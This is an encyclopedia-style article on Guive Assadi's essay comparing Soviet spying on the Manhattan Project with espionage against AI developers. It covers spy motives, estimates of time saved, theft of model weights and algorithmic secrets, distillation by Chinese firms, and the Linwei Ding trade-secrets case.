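# "Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance": Soviet atomic spying as a lesson for AI security

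## The post, the history behind it, and how much time spying saved the Soviet Union

"Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance" is an essay by Guive Assadi about how Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb programme during the Second World War, and what that history suggests about spying on the companies that build advanced AI. Assadi posted it in 2021, under the name GAA, on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two forums where people worried about the long-term risks of technology publish and debate research. A fellowship from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative supported the work, and Matthew Gentzel supervised it. The post is a shortened version of a report that has extra sections, a bibliography and an appendix listing the known spies.

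The companies in question are frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models of their time. A spy might want their model weights, among other things. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without paying to train it.

In the historical half of the post, Assadi argues that spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years, though Soviet scientists would have built one without it. In Assadi's account, the spies passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and methods for producing bomb fuel, and most of them acted out of conviction rather than for money. Two mutually hostile agencies were both responsible for catching them, while the American programme's leaders cared more about keeping it secret from Congress.

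Assadi draws some "tentative lessons" for AI from this history. Stolen ideas should matter less if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that existing techniques will yield transformative AI once models are large enough. Spying probably makes an AI race more dangerous, because it shrinks the front-runner's lead and makes the competitors more hostile to each other. People concerned about safety may therefore have reason to oppose it whichever side gains. Secrecy, the obvious remedy, also carries dangers. Assadi asks policy practitioners to weigh these points but does not recommend a security programme.

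Assadi relies on four scholarly books for the history: David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Alex Wellerstein's 2021 history of nuclear secrecy, and a 2009 study of KGB espionage by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev. The post also quotes primary documents, including Soviet cables that American codebreakers decrypted, Vassiliev's notes from the KGB archive, and the confession of the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

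### The bomb and the spies

The Manhattan Project, a secret American-led programme with British and Canadian participation, built the first atomic bombs. Its workforce peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand living in the United States, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates the American atomic monopoly from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The Soviet device was a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

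Soviet atomic spying began long before the American nuclear monopoly. In September 1941, a source in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Fuchs, who worked on the British programme and then from 1944 at Los Alamos, the American design laboratory, later supplied details of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies collected about 10,000 typewritten pages in total. Much of this material went to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet programme.

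Assadi has two reasons for thinking this bears on AI. The early nuclear years resemble the situations researchers imagine for advanced AI, in which rival powers compete for a technology that could change the balance between them. Governments might also strengthen the resemblance by deliberately imitating the Manhattan Project. The second reason looks stronger now than it did in 2021. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) lists a government-led effort akin to the Manhattan Project among the AI policies proposed since then.

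### How far the comparison carries

One commenter on the EA Forum was surprised that the post contained so little about AI being commercial and dual-use (the same systems have civilian and military uses), which the commenter had come to see as a major difference between the nuclear and AI races. Assadi agreed that the difference is very important and conceded that the post mostly covers it in passing. The main exception is the post's discussion of spies' motives, according to which money matters more in the private sector and corporate spies have traditionally risked being fired or sued, while atomic spies risked prison or execution.

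The reply also described a case left out of the final draft. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked at a civilian nuclear plant in the Netherlands, where security was light because the Dutch had no nuclear weapons and did not much care about nuclear secrecy. Khan took home what he learned there and became one of the most significant figures in Pakistan's weapons programme. If commercial work means weaker security, AI developers are easier targets than Los Alamos was, and the commenter's point may be a reason to worry more rather than to distrust the analogy.

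The contrast between state and private development remains standard. In discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026), the participants' first point was that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, whereas the private sector and commercial applications drive AI research.

Hatz's review of 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear past is the best guide to the wider argument. The works repeatedly describe the same differences between the two technologies. AI is intangible software, it develops at unprecedented speed, private industry dominates it, and outsiders find it very hard to verify what anyone is doing. No event has yet produced the kind of agreement about the danger that Hiroshima did. Hatz also cites an observation by Girish Sastry and colleagues that the release of trained model weights has no direct nuclear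 parallel. This matters for espionage in particular because someone who stole a bomb design in 1945 still had to make the plutonium.

Hatz still defends the comparison, because many of the ways scholars use it do not require a close match. They borrow concepts from it, or use it to see what will fail. Assadi's post would fit well enough among the cautionary uses, but it is not in the review's reference list. The review discusses espionage mainly through Ord's report, and most of the literature it covers is about treaties, inspection agencies, deterrence and regulation.

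The small number of cases is a more awkward limit. Hatz credits Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study of early plans for international control of the bomb Assadi also cites, with raising the "n=1 problem": history happened only once, which is weak evidence for a rule. Ord points out that all five major powers in the war tried to build a bomb, which allows some comparison. But only the Soviet Union had much success at spying, and Ord admits that very unusual factors may explain it, such as the supply of willing recruits in communist societies abroad. He still thinks spying will remain highly effective, but calls this a guess.

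### How much time did the spies save?

Most discussions start with Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, where he writes that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, two or three years later than it did. He bases this on the state of Soviet science. The country had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and competent engineers, and its research in 1939–41 had gone far toward establishing the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. The stolen papers were useful because the people reading them were already so advanced. In Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the book, Barry Rosenberg puts the saving more loosely, at "months or even years". Assadi finds two to three years believable but suspects that the figure is a subjective guess rather than the output of a model of bomb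 timelines.

There is a rough independent check on it in American experts' forecasts of the Soviet bomb from the late 1940s. Gordin notes that none of the forecasts explicitly allowed for Soviet spying, which was itself a secret, so the forecasters were unknowingly estimating how long a country without spies would take. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five. Both estimates give a date of 1951. In September 1948 the CIA thought the probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date was mid-1950.

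These estimates are close to Holloway's figure, but they are weak evidence. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and knew more about it than anybody, told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy. Gordin also shows that people repeated the estimate of "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, as if no time had passed.

Gordin also raises the most serious doubt about whether the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists checked, rechecked and adapted the stolen material, and in *Red Cloud at Dawn* he calls it an open question whether they came out ahead after all that labour. Rosenberg's summary of Holloway gives plenty of evidence that the intelligence was hard to use. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the reports were disinformation, meant to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no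 future. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars and left the physicists to investigate them independently. Stalin released serious money only after Hiroshima, almost four years after the first report from London.

Even so, Gordin grants that the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty". Kurchatov believed the intelligence also saved them work by letting them bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem.

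Assadi replies to Gordin that checking a design in hand should be easier than deriving a new one, and that this ought to be the default view without some further argument. This seems right, and an episode in Ord's report supports it. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium and the moderator (the material that slows neutrons down) formed a uniform mixture. In 1940 they calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which made it seem infeasible. Then in March 1943 they learned from espionage that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. This led them to try other layouts, and they almost immediately found the lattice arrangement that works. Verification took almost no effort here, because the valuable part of the secret was that a solution existed. The bomb design needed more checking, since an error or a planted flaw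 could have ruined a test, but two separate spies had delivered it, so the Soviets could check each report against the other.

Ord reports that people often estimate the saving at one to two years, and adds that nobody can know for sure. The upper figure comes from Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb, who explains how the spying saved time. The Soviets also learned from the March 1943 intelligence that reactors would produce plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb. Rhodes reckons that they would otherwise have learned this 29 months later, in August 1945, when the United States dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki and published an official account of the project.

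Getting the ideas earlier did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by the same amount, though. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. It had a couple of tonnes of uranium, but a graphite reactor needed about 50. Gordin argues in his essay that the uranium shortage, the state of heavy industry and the competing demands of the civilian economy slowed the Soviets most, and documents from Los Alamos could not fix those problems. Kurchatov said that uranium Soviet forces found in defeated Germany brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. That is as much time as all the spying saved, according to the lower of Ord's two figures. British scientists had worked legitimately inside the Manhattan Project, yet Britain did not test a bomb until 1952.

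So some of Rhodes's 29 months were probably wasted. But the detailed description of the plutonium bomb reached Moscow in the autumn of 1945, just when Stalin had told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, and a ready-made design could then save significant time. This evidence fits a saving of one to three years. Spying would have saved no time only if checking the information took as long as discovering it would have, a possibility Gordin raises but does not establish.

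In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 written testimony to the House intelligence committee, David Feith states that the United States kept its monopoly on the bomb only until Soviet spies had got inside the Manhattan Project. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because Fuchs was at Los Alamos by August 1944, before the monopoly began. If Feith means that spying ended the monopoly, he leaves out Soviet physics and Stalin's willingness to starve the civilian economy to build the bomb. On Holloway's dates, perfect security would have extended the US monopoly from four years to six or seven.

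The difference matters because Feith uses the example to argue for stronger protection of AI developers against hackers, disloyal employees and distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such protection may be justified, but the atomic precedent supports only the claim that security can delay a capable and determined rival by one to a few years, which is less than the sentence implies.

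### Korea

Assadi thinks that saving a year or a few was enough to matter, and uses the Korean War as an example. According to the post, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that the Americans would intervene. He agreed to one in 1950, "in part" because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter them. Without the spies, the Soviet Union would have built the bomb later, and the war might have started later or not at all.

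The timing supports Assadi's argument more than the post shows. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. A one-year delay, the lowest of the usual estimates, would have left Stalin without a tested bomb on that date, so it hardly matters here whether Holloway's or Ord's estimate is more accurate.

Assadi argues that the point survives even if Gordin is right that the spies only reduced uncertainty. Without them, the Soviets might have been unlucky and had to wait longer. One could object that they might equally have been lucky, since greater uncertainty about a date makes both earlier and later dates more likely. That objection doesn't apply to Korea, because the real bomb arrived in time for the decision and a less certain programme could only have lowered the chance of that. Reducing uncertainty also affects planning, since a leader can act more boldly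 when he knows a weapon is coming than when he only hopes it is.

The claim about Stalin's motive is the weak part of the argument. Assadi's source for it is the book by Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, which is a history of espionage, not of the war. Much else also changed between 1948 and 1950. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in mid-1949, and the Communists won the civil war in China that autumn. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, publicly described a defence perimeter in Asia that excluded South Korea. Any of these events, none of which depended on atomic spying, could have made an invasion look safer to Moscow.

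Holloway's account, as Carnegie Quarterly summarises it, gives further reason for caution. Stalin kept the 1949 test secret, and after the Americans announced it, his government made misleading claims about it. Holloway takes this as a sign that Stalin did not believe the test had made the Soviet Union secure. The country did not yet have a significant atomic capability. Stalin had also taken risks before he had a bomb, blockading Berlin in 1948 when only the United States had one.

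Espionage may have contributed to that earlier boldness in another way. According to the same summary, Moscow knew from Fuchs that the American stockpile was small. It grew from 9 weapons in 1946 to 13 a year later and 56 the year after that, which was still no serious danger to so vast a country. This knowledge could have emboldened Stalin regardless of when he got his own bomb, but Assadi does not count it. Assadi claims instead that without espionage there was a "substantially greater chance" that the war would have been delayed or avoided. That claim depends on the Soviet bomb having been a major factor in the 1950 decision, and the evidence in the post shows only that it was one of Stalin's considerations.

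## What a spy can carry away, from bomb designs to model weights

The time a spy saves a rival depends on what the spy can carry. Assadi distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. An abstract design is a simple idea that fits on a few pages. Detailed engineering takes far more paper because it includes material such as factory drawings. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, such as a sense of which research problems are promising.

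### What the atomic spies passed on

The plutonium bomb is Assadi's main example of an abstract design. The simplest kind of atomic bomb, the gun type, fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, and together they are big enough for a chain reaction. That method does not work with plutonium, which needs implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the core until it is dense enough to react. The Soviets needed the implosion design, which is much harder to work out.

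The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviets was adequate for making plutonium in a reactor, but separating enough enriched uranium for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Assadi concludes that leaked information can undermine the control of materials, although people usually treat controlling information and controlling materials as separate ways to stop the spread of weapons. The control of materials still had some effect, since the uranium shortage held the Soviet programme back.

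Fuchs and Ted Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, independently supplied the implosion design. The leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed, and a second, matching report made it much less likely that the FBI had planted the design.

Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing bomb fuel, and the Soviets needed engineering detail to produce their own. The spies passed on roughly 10,000 pages, enough to hold such detail. Fuchs and Hall both reported on ways of separating uranium. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge, the main enrichment site, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May supplied data on a reactor at Chalk River in Canada. A few spies also handed over objects. May gave the Soviets 162 micrograms of uranium-235, and David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, gave them part of a bomb's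 triggering mechanism.

General outlines were useful too, such as the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of its bomb programme, published in August 1945. General Groves thought that only the most technical secrets needed protection, while critics argued that knowing the broad shape of the programme would save a rival time. Gordin mostly sides with the critics. The Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of newly drafted engineers, and the spies' material filled some of its deliberate gaps.

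Assadi reports no comparable success in transferring tacit knowledge. The natural way to transfer it is to move the person who has it, but when the Soviet agents George Koval and Oscar Seborer left America for the Soviet Union, distrust limited how much anyone used them.

### The argument from scaling

Assadi's argument about AI depends on which of these kinds of knowledge separates the leading developer from the next one. It has four steps:

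1. Simple, abstract ideas are the easiest knowledge to steal.
2. Spying therefore matters most when the leader's advantage consists of such ideas.
3. If the scaling hypothesis is true, the leader has few of them. Existing techniques are enough, and what followers lack is hardware and the will to pay for it.
4. So spying matters less if the scaling hypothesis is true than if it is false.

On this view, if scaling is enough, probably no AI algorithm would be as useful to a thief as the implosion design was to the Soviets.

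In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series on the race to build advanced AI, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares AI secrets with those of trading firms. People in that business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thinks that many key AI algorithms are just as easy to pass on.

Assadi qualifies the conclusion. Even if the scaling hypothesis is true, a spy could pass on useful abstract ideas about what data to use, how to process it or how to assemble the computing power. Engineering detail may also matter. Assadi quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, a firm believer in scaling, who warns against underestimating the "tweaking and special sauce" needed to copy a large model. And if governments take over AI research and restrict the trade in chips, chipmaking secrets could become as valuable as the plans of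 Oak Ridge.

Research taste is the hardest thing to steal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes it as a sense for good problems that doctoral students pick up from their advisers' reactions. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, has reported that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced students, who have better taste than beginners. Nobody knows whether a similar gap separates the best AI company from the second best, but if it does, stolen documents alone will not close it.

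AI itself may weaken this protection. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research, which is close to Assadi's division. It also reports that AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time on a benchmark in 2024 and saturated that benchmark fifteen months later. A thief who copies a model that can do such work also gets some of the skill that used to exist only in people's heads.

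### Stealing the model itself

The short version of Assadi's post covers stolen ideas but not the theft of a trained model. This omission matters most if scaling works, meaning that capability comes mainly from enormous training runs. The product of an expensive training run is a file of numbers, and someone who copies it avoids the expense. Atomic spies could offer no such shortcut, because a country with a stolen bomb design still had to make the plutonium. Aschenbrenner compares stealing the weights to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. So the scaling hypothesis may make stolen ideas less valuable and stolen weights more valuable.

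One reply is that stolen weights go out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shows how quickly, using data that include the company's scores on an index of many benchmarks. According to a Chinese news report on the data, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 in November. A thief who copied Fable 5 in June would thus have been 16 points behind the newer model within five months. That is slightly more than the gap of about 15 points between OpenAI's o1 and the much weaker GPT-4o on the same index.

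A thief also needs a lot of chips to run a stolen model for many users, and cannot easily build the next model without the recipe. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China.

These replies work for an ordinary commercial model but are weaker for one that can do AI research, because a thief could use it to build a successor. The theft that most worries Aschenbrenner is one in which China copies the weights of an automated AI researcher just as such systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, erasing the American lead. A few months' delay would then offer little reassurance, since the thief would be improving the model too.

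Worries like this made weight security a subject of its own. In 2024 RAND, an American policy research institute, published a report on protecting the weights of advanced models. It set out five security levels, defined by the attackers each should stop. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, level 1 protects against hobby hackers and scattershot attacks by more advanced groups, and level 5 against the world's best cyber-espionage organisations, which can have more than 1,000 people. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said that a Manhattan Project for AI would need level 5.

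Developers were a long way from that in 2024. Google DeepMind's safety framework used its own security scale from 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner wrote that the company admitted to being at 0. He put North Korea's hackers at level 3, and thought that even level 4 would give a developer only a chance against a priority operation by the most capable states. He also reported one security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme on security, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority.

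Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required safeguards against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which are the attackers most relevant to a comparison with Soviet intelligence. The work was still unfinished in late 2026. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to concentrate on weight security and alignment research. Anthropic competes closely with OpenAI and Google, and would be unlikely to accept such a delay if it considered its weights safe.

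### Are the ideas worth stealing after all?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner had two immediate worries: the theft of model weights and, more seriously, the theft of algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind the next generation of models. He thought developers had a few years to learn to protect the weights but were already working out the secrets. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He estimated that keeping them from China could be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power.

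Kaplan's article supports this view of ideas. He writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than public estimates had typically assumed.

Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. Yet their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing well. Developers had to work out how to make this stage succeed, and a spy could have saved a competitor some of that work.

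Assadi's assumption was more reasonable in 2021. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes several years in which scale was the main driver of capabilities, and regulators could roughly predict what a model would be able to do from the resources that went into it. If algorithms now contribute more than scale, then by Assadi's reasoning spying has become more important.

The third step of Assadi's argument doesn't follow even if the scaling hypothesis is true. In that case existing techniques would eventually be enough, but a handful of secrets could still make the same results far cheaper for the leader, and a follower cares about cost. Suppose a secret method achieves the same result with a tenth of the computing power. For a follower, stealing it is worth about as much as having ten times as many chips, and the better scaling works, the more those chips are worth.

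AI developers behave as though their ideas are worth stealing. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers.

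However, a stolen algorithm may be worth less to a thief with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A thief without enough chips will therefore struggle to develop new methods after stealing the current ones.

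Assadi's point about uranium also applies to chips. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, much as the Allies tried to restrict access to ore. A better algorithm lets a developer get by with fewer chips, as the plutonium route let Soviet physicists get by with less uranium. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that the chip controls raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold, and complained that American companies were leaking algorithmic improvements of the same size, which would cancel out the effect of the controls.

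In a LessWrong comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argues that Kaplan's figure of 10^26 operations is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be dangerous. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. That reading is fair, so the figure does not show how little computing power a thief would need to match the frontier.

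### Copying without a spy

A competitor can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a product that the company sells. This requires no insider or stolen file.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, all Chinese companies, of distilling American AI models on a huge scale. The agencies' joint advisory (2026) says the companies have collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation generally legitimate and useful, but say that these campaigns are the core of the companies' development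 strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it.

The lag can be short. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, which had come out only in June.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators had already defended distillation in July, when American officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu. The regulators called it a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation, but none that tell companies to distil American models.

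Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies' evidence is inconclusive. A few billion tokens is little compared with the nearly 15 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, although a small amount of well-chosen data can make a large difference in the later stages of training. In one project that Reuters describes, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. But Alibaba had already trained that model, and that earlier training takes the most computing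 power.

The advisory's account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 appeared in January. Perhaps the agencies mean later versions of V3 and R1, but then GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot help explain the original R1, which first convinced many Americans that China was catching up.

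In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign developers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also expected the distilled models' abilities to become less valuable as American companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities without teaching developers how to build a better one. The Shanghai researchers worried that too much of it would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

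Although distillation is imperfect, it is still a serious gap in Assadi's argument. It gives a follower some of the benefit of the leader's algorithms and training runs, whichever matters more, and Reuters notes that it could undercut the chip controls. Better protection of weights does not stop it. The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers and share information with one another. Doing this is harder than guarding a laboratory because companies have to keep serving their legitimate customers.

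Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model was about seven points ahead of Fable 5.2, its best public one, and OpenAI also had an unreleased model. A rival who wanted either model would still need to break in or find an insider.

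## Why people spied, why they were not stopped, and what this implies for AI companies

Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, the two most important spies in the Manhattan Project, both volunteered. Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist Party activist who fled to England because his politics had made him a target of the Gestapo. When he began working on nuclear weapons there, he told a leader of the German Communists that he had information Soviet intelligence might want. He kept spying after Britain sent him to America, where his sister, Kristel Heineman, helped him several times to contact his courier, Harry Gold.

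Venona, an American project to decrypt Soviet cables, exposed Fuchs in 1949. The cables mentioned a spy with the cover names "Charles" and "Rest", and British and American investigators matched the details to Fuchs's background and movements. By then he was working at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. James Skardon of MI5, the British security service, told Fuchs that the spy must be either him or his twin brother, without revealing how MI5 knew. Skardon also repeatedly let Fuchs believe he could keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs denied everything at first but confessed after several interviews and went to prison.

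In his written confession, Fuchs said he had left the social democrats for the Communists because the social democrats had failed to stop Hitler. He said he had then learned to put party discipline above his conscience, and that one part of his mind could be at ease with his colleagues while another part spied on them. By 1949, he said, his conscience had reawakened and made him stop. After his release, he told KGB officers in a Moscow restaurant almost the opposite, that bourgeois ideas had led him astray and he had since corrected himself.

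Fuchs told each audience a story that suited it, so his actions are better evidence of his motives than his words. He offered his help unprompted and accepted money only later. He told his courier that he took it to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that the KGB used payments to bind its spies morally. This fits ideology much better than greed. Why he stopped spying is less clear, since he may have learned of the investigation.

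Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist on the project. In 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. Hall was also a communist, but his argument for spying was mostly about the balance of power. According to notes on the KGB's archive, he called the Soviet Union "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". Since nobody could take the bomb away from other countries, he wanted the Soviets to keep up with its development so that no one could blackmail them at a peace conference.

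After the American government made the Venona cables public in 1995, Hall defended himself in similar terms. He suggested that without a Soviet bomb, America might have dropped one on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. He also claimed that he had originally meant only to tell the Soviets that the American project existed. The KGB notes contradict this claim, because they record him saying that the Soviets should follow the progress of the project's experiments and construction.

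American investigators had known about Hall since soon after the war, but he did not confess when they questioned him. The government could not use secret evidence in court and did not want to reveal that it could read Soviet cables, so it let him go. In *Spy for No Country*, his 2023 book about Hall, the journalist Dave Lindorff argues that the US Air Force protected Hall to avoid losing Hall's brother Edward, one of its leading missile engineers. Both explanations could be true.

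### Ideology, money and family

Assadi concludes that ideology was by far the biggest motive of the Manhattan Project spies, and attributes this to the penalties, which included decades in prison and death. People who care only about themselves will rarely risk this for money. Those who do tend to be desperate or irrational, and make worse spies.

Relatives helped Fuchs, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer spy. Assadi suggests that family loyalty may have made the spying harder to stop. Greenglass still testified against his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius, and the United States executed them both.

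The KGB often paid even spies who had not asked for money. Assadi thinks this made it harder for them to quit, because a paid spy could no longer pretend to be doing something innocent and faced a heavier penalty if he confessed. That is plausible, but Fuchs is a poor example because he took the money, broke off contact anyway and then confessed, while Hall kept silent.

Another, simpler explanation for why ideology mattered so much is that communism had a large following among educated people worldwide, which Assadi considers an unusual advantage for the Soviet Union. No government today has an ideology with that kind of appeal to AI researchers abroad.

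### How the spies got past security

According to Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the Manhattan Project's counterintelligence had three aims: to stop spying by Germany and its allies; to stop spying by America's wartime allies, such as the Soviet Union; and to keep scientists from seeing the whole project and politicians and the public from learning that it existed. Only the effort against America's allies failed.

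Assadi suspects that the effort to hide the project from Congress drew attention away from catching spies. General Groves worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut it off, or subject its leaders to burdensome investigations after the war. He later told a congressional hearing that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on disloyalty. The FBI and Army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, also shared responsibility for catching spies.

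The most basic problem was that many of the world's best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union. Fuchs had been a Communist activist and Hall a communist labour organiser, so a background check could have found grounds to reject either. But the project needed such scientists during the war, and stricter vetting would have excluded some of them.

Fewer than 0.1% of the project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, though senior staff were overrepresented among the spies. A company could therefore lose its most important secrets even if almost all its employees were loyal.

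### Who might spy on an AI company

Assadi names several possible motives for AI spies. Nationalism, which motivated the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, is still widespread, and people may feel a patriotic duty to help a company in their home country. Some software engineers believe that code should be open to everyone and might leak it on principle. Money will probably matter more than it did at Los Alamos, because the penalties are lower. States might also force unwilling citizens or companies to help.

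A commenter on the EA Forum argued that governments are freer than companies to break the law, and can use blackmail, threats against relatives or seduction to recruit spies and keep them working. The commenter thought this might make corporate spying less common, but noted that this is little reassurance to an AI company targeted by a foreign government. The commenter admitted to being influenced by films and novels.

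Hall's reasoning also belongs on the list. Someone who thinks that no single company or country should control a very powerful technology has a reason to pass it to a rival, whether or not they are a communist. An AI researcher could come to that view after years of loyal work.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei (Leon) Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. The Wire China, a business magazine, covered his trial in detail.

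Ding began talking to a Chinese recruiter in 2020, who introduced him to six companies over the next two years, with little success. In May 2022 he had a call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. That month he began uploading Google's documents to a personal account. Rongshu offered him 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,000. In 2023 he left Rongshu to found his own company, Zhisuan, while Google was still paying him. He told investors in Beijing that he would replicate Google's computing platform, upgrade it and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

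In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he took more than two thousand pages of trade secrets, covering Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates them. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

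In August, less than seven months after the convictions, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Unlike theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains.

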